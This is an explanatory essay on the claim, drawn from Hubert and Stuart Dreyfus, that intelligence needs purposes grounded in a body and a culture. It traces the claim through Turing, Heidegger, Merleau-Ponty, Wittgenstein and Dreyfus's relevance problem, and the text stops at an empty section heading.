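# Does General Intelligence Require Goals Grounded in a Body and a Culture?

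## What is the claim that intelligence needs an organism's goals?

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that thinking depends on wanting, because a creature deals sensibly with the world only when some things in the world matter to it. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, published in the *Daedalus* issue *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering there, wrote that intelligence "has to be motivated by purposes in the organism" and by "goals picked up by the organism from an ongoing culture". In its strongest form, the claim is that a machine with no living body and no upbringing cannot be generally intelligent, however good its program.

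The sentence appears in the last paragraph of a history of two rival research programmes. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their followers wrote programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Frank Rosenblatt and his successors trained networks of simple artificial neurons on examples. The brothers thought the symbolic programme was failing. They were only slightly more favourable to the networks, which they thought might be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

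The claim follows if Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein were right that nobody can turn everyday life into a theory made of facts and rules. Anyone who doubts their view can also doubt the claim.

The phrase "has to be" makes this a claim about necessity, not just a description of people. It does not specify the kind of necessity, and the possible readings differ widely.

On this view, "motivated by" means that purposes shape thinking, rather than just accompany it, by settling which features of a situation count. The article borrows Wittgenstein's point that it makes no sense to ask for the simple parts of a chair without some purpose for dividing it. A carpenter who has to mend the chair will divide it differently from a mover who has to get it up the stairs.

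The brothers' preceding paragraph helps explain what they meant by "purposes in the organism". They argued that a network could learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body that moves as ours does and can be injured. The word "in" matters because a designer may have a purpose for a machine that has no purpose of its own.

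The last phrase adds culture. A baby gets hungry without being taught, but wanting to publish a proof or win an election makes sense only where other people already do such things. The article uses Heidegger's example of a hammer. Using a hammer is a skill that belongs to a social arrangement of equipment, purposes and human roles. People enter that arrangement through socialisation, which means growing up among others who already live in it and who correct their mistakes.

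The "and" in the sentence makes both purposes and a culture necessary for intelligence. An octopus has purposes but, as far as anyone knows, not much of a culture, so on a literal reading it would not count as intelligent. The brothers were probably thinking only of people.

### Turing's earlier version

Both halves of the idea predate 1988. In *Intelligent machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing (1948) considered building a thinking machine by replacing a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. It would have a body but lack an organism's interests. Turing remarked that it would still have no contact with food, sex, sport and many other things that interest human beings.

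Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but much too slow. He proposed instead to see what a brain could do more or less without a body, with sight, speech and hearing at most. He listed five fields for it: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography looked best to him because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning a language would be the most impressive achievement because it is the most human of the five, but he suspected that it depended too much on sense organs and movement.

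The cultural half of the claim is also in this report. Turing pictured an infant's cortex as an "unorganised machine" that suitable training can organise. He held that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that he must live among other people and absorb their techniques over roughly his first twenty years. In Turing's view, the human community as a whole, more than any individual, carries out the search for new techniques.

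Turing agreed with much of what Dreyfus and Dreyfus would later hold about where human intelligence comes from, but still thought a bodiless machine worth trying. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that researchers could start with an abstract activity like chess, or give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English, and he advised them to try both. He also suggested programming a simple "child machine" and educating it, which made upbringing part of his plan for the machine.

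### Goals, bodies, grounding and training

The argument depends on a few words that authors use differently, especially "goal". Ma and Narayanan (2026) give a minimal account in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. To have motivation, a system needs a current state, a desired future state, and a way to rank what it perceives as better or worse for getting from one to the other. Many machines come close to this, such as a thermostat that has a target of 20 degrees and acts to reach it.

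But when the thermostat fails, the cold may well harm the person in the room, though not the thermostat. An objective is an explicit target or score that people build or train a machine to reach. A need is something whose lack harms the system itself. Organismic goals are those that arise from a living thing's needs, such as food, safety and company. Ma and Narayanan see no deep divide between objectives and needs, since they regard survival as one more goal, only an unusually hard and long-lasting one. The difference seems to matter a good deal to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who include vulnerability to injury on their list.

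"Embodiment" is just as ambiguous. Ma and Narayanan use the word for spatial presence in the physical world, so a warehouse robot is embodied but a program browsing the internet is not, even though it runs on a physical computer. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, focus instead on a body's need for resources, which they say drives behaviour in most agents. On their account, chatbots have no needs and therefore no curiosity. In the fullest sense, embodiment means having a body that senses, acts and can come to harm, and an argument that relies on one of those features may not apply to the others.

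Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about. A program can store the word "water" and combine it correctly with other words, but that doesn't explain what makes the word about water. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes a version in which the connection must be sensory, so a system's symbol for red has to trace back to seeing red. Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding, but they think a digital environment could supply it without a body, provided that the environment has consistent rules and responds to what the system does.

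The dispute now centres on large language models. Each is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units with adjustable connections, which developers train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. These models work with language, the field Turing had thought least feasible for a machine without a body. Developers usually train them further to answer questions, reason and act through software tools, often by reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the connections so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In one common variety, the reward reflects people's judgements about which answers are better. Turing's 1948 report described a crude form of reinforcement learning, in which "pleasure" and "pain" inputs fixed or cancelled a machine's tentative habits. A reward of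 this kind is an objective, but the definition leaves open whether it could ever amount to a need.

### Four theses and three strengths

The 1988 sentence combines several requirements, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. Intelligence might require a body, life, socialisation, or needs, meaning things whose lack harms the system.

Having a body, having needs, being alive and being socialised do not always go together. A factory robot has a body but probably has no needs. A bacterium is alive and can starve, but it has no upbringing. A language model has learned from a vast quantity of human writing without a body or a life, though people disagree on whether that usefully resembles socialisation. A robot that must find its own electricity or break down permanently is harder to classify. It seems to have a need without being alive, though some people think nothing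 can be at stake for a thing that is not alive.

Each thesis also comes in three strengths. Taken as a definition, it means that nothing without the feature would count as intelligent, no matter what it did. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper on what AI and neuroscience can learn from each other, broadly describes intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. If that is what the word means, only an organism can be intelligent, and no experiment with a machine could show otherwise. The paper's conclusion, however, could turn out to be false. It hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents.

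A thesis about practice allows that an intelligence without the feature is conceivable but denies that there is a workable way to produce one. Chalmers shows how much this can differ from the definitional claim. He accepts that a human born with no working senses, including the bodily ones, would very likely never come to think, given ordinary biology and present medicine, but he argues that a thinker that has never sensed anything is possible in principle. He also distinguishes needing senses now from needing to have had them at some time, which matters for anything that might learn with a body and later do without one.

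The weakest thesis is only that humans became intelligent this way, and it allows that other routes may exist. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. Anyone proposing a requirement therefore has to show that every general intelligence would need it, not merely that humans happen to have it.

| Intelligence needs... | By definition | In practice | Only as the human route |
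|---|---|---|---|
| a body | Nothing bodiless counts as intelligent | No system can learn enough without sensing and acting through a body | Humans learned through bodies; another learner might not have to |
| needs | Solving a problem is intelligent only if something is at stake for the solver | A learner that lacks needs never finds out what is relevant | Hunger and fear shaped human minds; a score might shape another kind |
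| life | Intelligence is a kind of living activity | Only living things can keep up the adaptation that intelligence takes | Evolution got there with living things; engineers may get there without them |
| socialisation | Being intelligent includes sharing a community's standards | No individual can acquire enough alone | Children learn from their elders; a machine might learn in some other way |

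Turing's remark about the isolated man belongs in the "in practice" column of the last row. It is about people and does not imply that a machine would also need company. Claims about "thought" in general need similar care because, as Chalmers notes, it is much more plausible that some thinking draws on the senses or the body than that all of it does. The concept of red is a good candidate for such dependence, unlike the concept of two.

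### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence is roughly the ability to deal well with a wide and open-ended range of problems, including new ones, but people who accept that definition can mean quite different things by it.

One meaning of general intelligence is breadth of performance. Bakshi, adapting a formal definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines it as the capacity to gain and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. This definition doesn't depend on what the system is made of or why it acts. Ma and Narayanan say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, as long as it achieves its goals effectively. They class emotion, consciousness and the ability to set oneself new goals as human properties rather than parts of intelligence.

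The other is humanlike understanding. Dreyfus and Dreyfus judge networks against the common sense that lets a person adapt to a new context, which they call "a truly human intelligence". Similarly, *NeuroAI and Beyond* grants that language models may already show simulated general intelligence, but suggests that actual general intelligence may require a body.

What could count as evidence depends on how general intelligence is defined. If it means breadth of performance, a machine that handled new problems of every kind without needs or an upbringing would refute the 1988 claim. If it means humanlike understanding, the same machine might not refute the claim, because a critic could reply that it doesn't understand in the way people do. The claim is then much harder to refute, but it may become trivial, since hardly anyone would be surprised that a humanlike mind requires a humanlike life.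 Turing recognized this distinction in 1950, when he asked whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does.

It is easy to confuse humanlike intelligence with intelligence in general. Pothos and Widdows distinguish building systems that behave intelligently from re-creating human intelligence, and they want a notion of intelligence wide enough to include agents with no embodiment. Yet a few pages later they list embodiment among the four elements of intelligence. The 1988 article makes a similar move in its last two paragraphs, from what a network would need to make "humanlike" associations to what "intelligence" has to have. The brothers had an argument connecting the two, about how a learning machine could tell a sensible generalisation from a silly one. If a sensible generalisation is simply one that people would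 accept, little more is needed to get from the claim about humanlike intelligence to the claim about intelligence in general. If a machine could generalise well in ways that people would not, the general claim needs further support.

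## What did Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein say about purposes?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus looked for that support in philosophers who were working on other questions. Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), asked what it means for anything to be. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), wrote about perception and the body as people experience them. Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), was mainly trying to clear up confusions about language and the mind. None of them discussed how to build an intelligent machine, and only Wittgenstein mentioned thinking machines, in a few short remarks. But they all wrote a lot about how purposes make the world intelligible to people.

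### Heidegger's hammer

Heidegger uses *Dasein*, the ordinary German word for existence, to name the kind of entity that each of us is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* explains that he prefers it to "human being" because he is describing our way of being, not doing anthropology, psychology or biology.

For Heidegger, Dasein's basic condition is being-in-the-world. People are in the world more as they are in a home they know their way around than as water is in a glass, which is only a matter of location. In his sense, a chair pushed up against a wall doesn't touch it, because nothing, including the wall, is there *for* the chair.

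Heidegger's best-known example of how people encounter things is the hammer. A carpenter who is hammering well focuses on the work, with little attention to the hammer. Heidegger calls the hammer's way of being in use readiness-to-hand. He contrasts it with presence-at-hand, which is how a thing exists when it merely lies there with a certain weight and shape. The carpenter knows the hammer's readiness-to-hand by hammering, which nobody can replace by looking harder at the hammer, and is guided by a practical kind of sight that takes in the whole job.

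Heidegger also thinks that a piece of equipment, such as a hammer, is what it is only because it belongs with other equipment. His example is a study, with its pen, ink, paper, blotting pad, table, lamp, and so on, out to the room itself.

Heidegger then traces what the hammer is for. The hammer is for hammering, and the carpenter hammers to fasten something, which protects against bad weather, for the sake of giving somebody shelter. The chain ends there because being sheltered is a way for a person to live and matters to that person for its own sake, whereas boards and nails are used for some further job. Heidegger calls this end point the "for-the-sake-of-which". People understand the chain from that end. Someone making a home sees the loose board as something to fasten, and so sees the hammer as the thing to pick up. Heidegger calls the whole web of such relations "significance", and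 thinks it is what makes a world a world.

When a carpenter's hammer breaks or goes missing, the carpenter suddenly notices it and what it was for. Heidegger takes this as a sign that the carpenter understood the whole workshop all along without thinking about it. This seems right to many readers as a description of experience, but it doesn't explain how that understanding works. The carpenter's brain might be doing a lot of calculation outside awareness.

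### Why not just add values to the facts?

A natural alternative is to start with neutral objects and then add what they are good for. Heidegger attributes this starting point to Descartes, who held that material things fundamentally consist of extension in space. One could then add predicates such as "useful" and "beautiful" until the bare thing became a tool.

Heidegger thinks adding values to a bare object doesn't explain what a tool is, partly because a value of this kind is just one more property of the object. If we listed "useful" beside "weighs half a kilo", we still wouldn't know what being useful consists in. To know which values to add, one must also already understand the tool as a whole, and the values were supposed to provide that understanding. People also see a door or a table from the start, rather than seeing a bare thing and then adding a value to it, and it takes some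 effort to see only a shape.

Suppose a hammer is labeled "good for driving nails". The label helps only a person who knows what nails are for and when a job calls for one. It's misleading if the fastener is a screw, or if a baby is asleep next door. Further labels could cover those cases, but they would have exceptions too, since what the hammer is good for depends on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the things people can use and the objects a physicist would list need not match one to one, so there may be no fixed set of things to label.

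These are good reasons to doubt that isolated labels are enough, but they seem weaker against a description that also includes all the relations. Heidegger grants that one can treat significance formally as a system of relations. But he says that doing so flattens the phenomena until their real content may be lost, and that the relations resist "mathematical functionalization". He asserts this more than he argues for it. Dreyfus quotes this passage in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer* (1998) against attempts to write common sense down as facts.

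### Care and "the one"

Heidegger uses "Dasein" for the kind of entity each of us is, one whose own being is an issue for it. He sums up Dasein's way of being as care. By this he means that people are always ahead of themselves, pursuing some possibility, in a world they were already in and among things they are dealing with. Care in this sense is not worry, and even a carefree person has it, as does a scientist who is only observing.

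Heidegger resists comparing this to an organism with needs, though the phrase "purposes in the organism" in the 1988 article suggests the comparison. He denies that care can be built from drives, urges or wishes, because he thinks that in people these already presuppose care. He also refuses to define Dasein as life plus something extra, as in the old definition of humans as rational animals. He thinks we understand mere life only by starting from our own existence and taking things away. So the shelter that the hammer ultimately helps provide is more than a way to keep dry. A monk and a property developer may both need a roof, but it has a different place in each of their lives.

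*Being and Time* therefore gives less support to the thesis about needs than one might expect. Heidegger doesn't argue that only a creature with biological needs could have its own being at issue, and the step from care to hunger and injury requires that argument.

Heidegger helps more with culture than with the body. He says that who lives an ordinary life is mostly *das Man*, rather than a particular self. His translators render the term as "the they" and many readers as "the one", as in "one doesn't do that". People enjoy themselves, judge books and even keep away from the crowd as one does. The one also lays out the everyday web of significance, so a person finds purposes such as being a carpenter or a good host already available. It narrows the choice to what is familiar, attainable and respectable.

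Heidegger describes this with obvious distaste and calls it a dictatorship. Yet he also counts the one as part of Dasein's positive makeup, and says that a person who takes hold of their own life modifies the one but never gets free of it. The one doesn't explain why any of these purposes should matter to anybody. A culture can offer a child the role of carpenter, and could presumably offer it to a robot, but care has to come from whoever takes up the role.

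Readers disagree about what can be Dasein. The American philosopher John Haugeland took it to be any coherent pattern that conformity produces and maintains, so a language or a science might count as Dasein even though neither is an organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the textual support for this equivocal at best. Heidegger says that language and science have Dasein's kind of being, not that they are Dasein, and he repeatedly uses the word for individual people. The same entry notes that Heidegger leaves open whether some non-human beings share our kind of being, but he offers no test for recognising one.

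He is less open-minded about animals. In lectures of 1929–30 he called the animal "poor in world" and human beings "world-forming". *Animality Revisited*, an essay on his earlier lectures, traces this contrast partly to the human ability to articulate how things matter. But *To do what one ought to do* (2011) points out that later in the same course he questioned whether animals are accurately described as deprived of a world. If the contrast holds, a hungry animal has needs but lacks the kind of world in which something can be understood as a hammer. Organismic goals would then be far from enough for human understanding as Heidegger sees it.

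Heidegger barely discusses the body in the book. In a passage on left and right, he notes that gloves come in left- and right-handed versions and hammers don't. He says our "bodily nature" raises its own set of problems, which he won't treat there.

### Merleau-Ponty and the case of Schneider

In writing about purposes, Merleau-Ponty relied heavily on one patient, Johann Schneider, a German soldier whom a shell splinter had wounded in the back of the head in the First World War. The psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein studied him for years. Schneider made leather wallets, and at his workbench he was quick and competent. He responded to the scissors and leather with the right movements and didn't have to look for his hands. If a mosquito bit him, he reached straight for the spot. But he couldn't simply point to his nose when a doctor asked him to.

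Schneider had to prepare even to raise an arm on request when his eyes were shut. He moved his whole body, gradually confined the movement to the arm, and swung his head to find out which way was up. When the doctors asked him to draw a circle in the air, he made rough movements until one happened to curve, and then quickly completed the circle. He evidently understood the request, since he could tell which attempts had failed. Merleau-Ponty concluded that Schneider could still think and move, but lacked something between the two. Merleau-Ponty called it motor intentionality, the body's own directedness towards a goal. For example, someone who beckons to a friend across the street doesn't first think of an arm movement and then carry it out.

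Merleau-Ponty thought Schneider's impairment went beyond movement. Perceiving, thinking and wanting all depend, he wrote, on an "intentional arc" that "projects round about us our past, our future" and our human setting. Because of this arc, a healthy person already experiences a situation in terms of what they have done before and what they might do next. Merleau-Ponty thought the arc had weakened in Schneider, who never went for a stroll, only on errands, and who walked past Goldstein's house without recognising it unless he had set out to go there.

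In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) explains the arc through how people learn skills. A novice at chess adds up the values of the pieces. After many games, the same player sees a weak king's side as a place to attack. On this account, experience has changed how the board looks, and the player doesn't need to consult a stored record of earlier games. Each new situation refines the player's responses, so the arc works as a loop between the player and the board. Dreyfus thinks simulated neural networks have some of the same structure, so the idea of an arc doesn't by itself rule machines out.

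Schneider's sight was badly damaged too, and he could make the requested movements if he watched the limb. He may therefore have lost the ability to picture movements, while touch alone was enough for his work at the bench. Merleau-Ponty rejects this explanation because he doesn't think sight and touch can be separated so neatly in a person. Jensen (2009), in *Motor intentionality and the case of Schneider*, finds a different problem. Merleau-Ponty uses Schneider's fluent movements to show motor intentionality in a pure form and his failures to show what happens when it is damaged, but the same patient can't easily illustrate both. Jensen recommends keeping the second use, which he thinks fits Gelb and Goldstein's descriptions better.

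Gardner goes further and argues that Merleau-Ponty's claims about perception belong to transcendental philosophy, which asks what makes experience possible. If so, it's a mistake to judge them as a theory in the philosophy of mind, and perhaps also to treat them as a specification that a robot might meet.

As evidence, Schneider's case is a problem for the view that a body and needs are enough. He had a living body that could be hurt and had grown up in a human culture, yet he had lost much of his ability to deal with merely possible situations. The case can't show that a body, needs and a culture are necessary, because he had all of them. He also often managed by using inference instead. When the doctors gave him an object to feel, he counted the corners, noted that the sides were equal, and slowly but correctly inferred that it was a die.

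### How a rule fails to apply itself

Wittgenstein approaches purposes by asking what makes an action correct. In section 185 of the *Investigations*, a teacher has trained a pupil to continue number series, including "add 2", and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil says that he went on in the same way.

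The pupil has behaved as if the rule for getting from a number *n* to the next one were:

- *n* + 2 for numbers below 1000
- *n* + 4 from 1000 up to 2000
- *n* + 6 from 2000 up to 3000, and so on

Every example the pupil has seen fits this rule as well as it fits "add 2", and the examples fit infinitely many other rules too. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may also take the explanation in an unexpected way. Giving him a second rule for interpreting the first raises the same problem, because he has to apply that rule too.

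In section 201, Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox. With enough ingenuity, one can interpret a rule so that any action agrees with it. But then any action can also conflict with it, and it makes no sense to speak of agreement or conflict. He answers that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they do when they follow the rule or break it. A signpost guides walkers because there is an established custom of going by signposts. For the same reason, he denies that following a rule could be something only one person did, only once.

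The practice gives learners training and correction rather than another instruction, which would itself need interpreting. It also gives them a settled way of going on, which makes 1004 a mistake and not just a different choice. Wittgenstein also brings in purposes when he asks in section 88 whether it is inexact to give a joiner the width of a table without specifying it to the nearest thousandth of an inch. One can't answer without knowing what the measurement is for.

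In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a famous reading of Wittgenstein on which the practice must be shared. He imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added larger numbers, Kripke argued, no fact about that person alone shows that they meant plus rather than quus. But others can accept them as an adder because their answers agree with the community's. Critics reply that the paradox troubles only those who think all understanding is interpretation, a view Wittgenstein calls a misunderstanding in the same section where he states the paradox. Some add that a lone castaway with regular habits of checking could follow rules.

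If the critics are right, Wittgenstein's argument doesn't show that a thinker needs a culture. Even on Kripke's reading, a thinker may need less than Dreyfus and Dreyfus claim, because acceptance depends on giving the right answers, which a machine might do without anything like a childhood.

### What is a form of life?

In section 241 an imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein is saying that human agreement decides what is true. He replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which is an agreement in form of life, not in opinions. In the next section he adds that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions, and he compares this with measuring. If people with rulers got wildly different results, there would be no such thing as measuring, and two people could not argue about the length of a table.

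Interpreters have relied heavily on the phrase, though Wittgenstein rarely uses it. The philosopher Peter Hacker, a leading commentator, counts only three occurrences in the *Investigations* and considers the German word to have been quite ordinary by then. So readers have had to work out its meaning mostly from the surrounding remarks, which suggest different interpretations.

Some of Wittgenstein's remarks support a biological reading of "form of life". He lists giving orders, asking questions and chatting as parts of our natural history, along with walking, eating and drinking. He also compares the pupil who, told to keep adding 2, writes 1004 after 1000 to a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Such a person would be very hard to teach. Other remarks suggest that a form of life is cultural and that there could be many of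 them. Just after imagining a language made up only of orders and reports in battle, Wittgenstein says that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. The sociologist Harry Collins develops this cultural reading.

The biological and cultural readings are compatible up to a point, since training in arithmetic works only on pupils who react to teaching in roughly the usual ways, but those reactions alone don't contain any arithmetic. Both readings matter for the 1988 claim, because the biological one implies that a machine would lack the responses that make human teaching work, and the cultural one implies that it would lack the upbringing. Either way, this shows at most that the machine might not end up with our concepts. Wittgenstein remarks that if some very general facts of nature had been different, people might intelligibly have formed different concepts.

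Wittgenstein's comments on machines are brief. In section 281, he writes that people can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it sees, is blind, or is conscious. In section 359, he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and remarks that the human body comes about as close as anything could to being such a machine. In section 360, he considers the objection that a machine surely can't think, asks whether that is an empirical statement, and answers that it isn't. He writes that people say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks, and adds that they also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits.

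In section 360, Wittgenstein is describing how people use the word "think", not proving that machines can't do it. He doesn't say how closely something must resemble a human being, or whether it needs a face that can wince or only the ability to hold a good conversation. Nor does he rule out a change in how people use the word. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

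## Why did Dreyfus think relevance depends on human needs?

Long before the *Daedalus* article, Hubert Dreyfus had applied these ideas about tools, bodies and rules to computers. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he tried to explain why the AI programs of the 1960s did well on small, well-defined problems but stalled on larger ones. Most of those programs stored facts and applied rules to them. Marvin Minsky, who led much of the work at MIT, guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and about a million to be very intelligent.

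Dreyfus thought the number of facts was only part of the difficulty. A person deciding what to do picks out the few facts that matter without checking all the others, and nobody knew how to make a program do that. This is the relevance problem. He concluded that people can solve it because they have needs. The argument comes together in chapters 7 to 10 of the book and goes roughly like this:

1. Any fact may matter in some situation, and no fact matters in all of them.
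2. A machine that works from stored facts therefore has to select the ones that matter now. It can't check them all, and if it rules some out for good, it will sometimes rule out the one it needed.
3. If it selects by rules, the right rule depends on the situation, so it needs another rule for recognising the situation. That rule depends on a wider situation, and so on without end.
4. People do find what matters, so they must have some way of avoiding this regress.
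5. They avoid it because their concerns already organise what they notice. They never start from a heap of neutral facts.
6. Their concerns rest on bodily needs, which begin vague and which culture makes specific.
7. A list of objectives can't replace such needs, because people discover what they need only by satisfying the need, and a digital machine has nothing but definite states.
8. So nobody can program a digital computer to have the intelligence of a human adult.

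Dreyfus's conclusion is narrower than the book's title. He was arguing about digital computers, and he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body if they used parts enough like our own.

### Betting on a horse

Dreyfus argues that a fact is relevant only in relation to a purpose. The weight of chess pieces has no bearing on which move to make, for example, but it might matter to someone who manufactures chess sets. He concludes that a programmer can't sort facts into relevant and irrelevant ones in advance.

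Dreyfus's main example is horse racing. A program could use the horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition, and Dreyfus grants that it might beat the average gambler with those facts alone. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Gamblers don't know everything either, but they can see that a fact like this matters if they come across it.

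The philosopher Charles Taylor, who had taught a seminar on the manuscript, developed the example in a letter that Dreyfus quotes at length. Suppose a jockey's mother died yesterday. The jockey may be a poor bet today, because people often do less than their best just after a close relative dies. Even if the machine has that general fact in its memory, it still has to find it when choosing a bet. Whoever entered the fact could hardly have tagged it "useful for betting on horses", because it bears on an endless range of other things.

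The machine might look up everything connected with the concepts it is working on. But a jockey is a man who rides a horse, and Taylor jokes that searching "man" and "horse" would bring back all the facts about centaurs. The machine might then test each fact for its effect on the race, but it would have to work out the probable consequences of both the mother's death and a second cousin's election as dogcatcher in another city before it could ignore the cousin. Dreyfus thinks a machine that did this for every possibly relevant fact would never finish predicting a single race. He doesn't think random sampling would help, since the machine would need a list of all the possibly relevant facts, or of all their kinds, to sample from.

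### A situation inside a situation

Perhaps the machine should first work out what sort of situation it is in, and then consider only the facts that usually matter there. In Dreyfus's example, the machine has to know whether it is dealing with a home, a hospital or a fight before it can know what a knife means. In a home, the knife probably has to do with eating.

But the program also has to recognise the home. At a social gathering, what people are wearing and doing usually matters, while the number of insects in the room and the look of the clouds at noon don't. A program would need this information before it could identify the gathering, so it would need a wider context, such as social life, and then a still wider one, human activity as a whole. Dreyfus doubts that it makes sense to speak of recognising the widest context, human life, since people take it for granted in being people. He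 quotes Wittgenstein's remark that forms of life are what we have to accept as given.

The regress would end if some signals always mattered and always meant the same thing. Some animals have signals like this, such as the red spot that triggers feeding behaviour in herring gull chicks. Dreyfus could find none in human adults, who can override the usual significance of almost anything.

He also considers a more promising solution, that people update their sense of what was important a moment ago instead of recognising each situation from scratch. That only moves the question back to how a person first gets a sense of what is important. Babies seem to be born with fixed responses to a few things, such as nipples and smiles, and Dreyfus accepts that learning could never begin without them. He objects that nobody had explained how a child gets from fixed responses to flexible ones. The objection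 is fair, but it applies to him too, because children do make this transition and he calls it obscure without explaining it himself.

### Why the gambler notices the obituary

Taylor argues that people notice relevant facts without having to look for them. A gambler who wants to pick a winner sees the race as a risky undertaking that takes all the effort of horse and jockey, so anything that might reduce that effort stands out. When the gambler reads in the obituaries that the mother of Smith, a jockey known to be easily upset, has died, the news stands out, and for once the gambler bets against past form.

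On this view, the concern and the noticing aren't separate. Taylor imagines being among thugs and afraid for his life. Being afraid is seeing the bulge in one thug's pocket as a menace, so he doesn't have to retrieve the bulge as a separate fact. Similarly, the gambler doesn't need a stored list of things that can go wrong for jockeys. Someone who knows in a general way what it is to strain to win can think of examples as needed, and someone who has ridden horses can think of better ones.

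Dreyfus found the same pattern in perception. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who takes the apple for wax, and like moisture to someone who takes it for fresh fruit. A person who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk at first tastes neither one. Once they guess "milk", they can recognize its other qualities, such as whether it's sour or skimmed. They guess "milk" rather than "gasoline" because being in the middle of a meal already limits what they expect. He thinks a computer could at best test a series of hypotheses against the data, whereas people's expectations also change what the data are like for them.

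The milk example is good evidence about experience, but it doesn't show much about machines. A program could also use the fact "this is a meal" to rank milk above gasoline. It is harder to explain how the program would select that fact instead of another, so the appeal to perception leads back to the relevance problem.

Dreyfus thinks people acquire these expectations as bodily skills. He asks the reader to imagine waving a hand at random and happening to touch something. If the touch satisfies a need to cope with things, the person can do it again. They don't have to calculate the position of the hand and the object, as the programmers of MIT's robot arm did. The need makes that one movement, among many, worth repeating.

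### Why not give the machine a list of objectives?

If concerns determine what is relevant, a programmer might try to give a machine concerns. One option is a utility function, which decision theorists use to assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The machine then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

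Suppose a horse is running at odds of 4 to 1 and the machine can stake $10, so it wins $40 or loses $10. If the horse has a 25% chance, the bet is worth 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 10, or $2.50 on average. If the jockey's grief cuts the chance to 15%, the average is 0.15 × 40 − 0.85 × 10, a loss of $2.50, and the machine shouldn't bet. But nothing in the utility function connects the obituary with the 25%. This is roughly Dreyfus's objection that attaching values to facts only gives the machine more facts to search.

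Satosi Watanabe, a scientist working on pattern recognition, had already argued that people have values whereas machines have only objectives. He also had a mathematical reason to think that intelligence needs some sense of what is important. Things that are either black or white, and either round or square, come in four kinds. If every way of grouping the kinds counts as a property, there are 16 properties, and any two different kinds share exactly four of them. A black circle then has as much in common with a white square as with a black square. People find the black circle more like the black square because they treat colour and shape as more important than odd groupings such as "black and round, or white and square".

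The theorem shows that judging similarity requires weighting some properties more than others, but it doesn't show where the weights have to come from. Dreyfus noticed this gap, and complained that Watanabe never explains why values aren't just vague objectives, which a programmer could represent as a range of numbers.

Dreyfus answered by pointing to differences between a person's concerns and a machine's list of goals. Each goal on the list has to be specific, while a person makes a concern only as specific as the situation requires. The machine also checks its list at set points to measure its progress, while a person's interest in a goal shapes what they notice all along. This was a fair description of the programs of the time, but these limits seem to come from how people had written those programs, and a better program might not have them.

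Dreyfus departs from Heidegger in explaining where objectives come from. He found Heidegger's account of concern too abstract, because it explains why things matter in general but not why any particular thing does. So he turned to Samuel Todes, who wrote his 1963 Harvard doctoral dissertation on the human body. According to Todes, people who feel a need don't at first know what they need. They are restless or uncomfortable, and they search until something gratifies them. It then seems to them that they had needed this thing all along, so they overlook how indefinite the need was before they satisfied it.

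Dreyfus's example is falling in love. A man who falls in love with a particular woman didn't need her before they met. Afterwards he does, and he looks back on his earlier life as one in which he lacked her. He couldn't have included this need in any list he wrote beforehand. Falling in love has changed what he needs and how important other things in his world are to him.

Culture can change needs in the same way. Dreyfus says that Christianity made possible a kind of love that the ancient Greeks couldn't have had, and made their heroism look like pride. He concludes that human nature isn't fixed, even in its instincts, so there is no final list of needs to program. As in the 1988 sentence, the organism supplies a real but vague need, and the culture helps settle what it is a need for.

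Todes's account seems right about love and much else, such as finding a vocation. It's less clear that the account rules out a programmed objective. A baby doesn't know that milk will end its discomfort, but something in its body registers that the discomfort has ended. A designer could perhaps build a similar signal into a machine and let the machine discover what triggers it. Dreyfus would have to say that gratification is more than a fixed signal. He has a case with love, because the relationship changes what the lover finds gratifying, but a much weaker one with hunger, which is closer to what most people mean by a bodily need.

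### Are human drives parochial?

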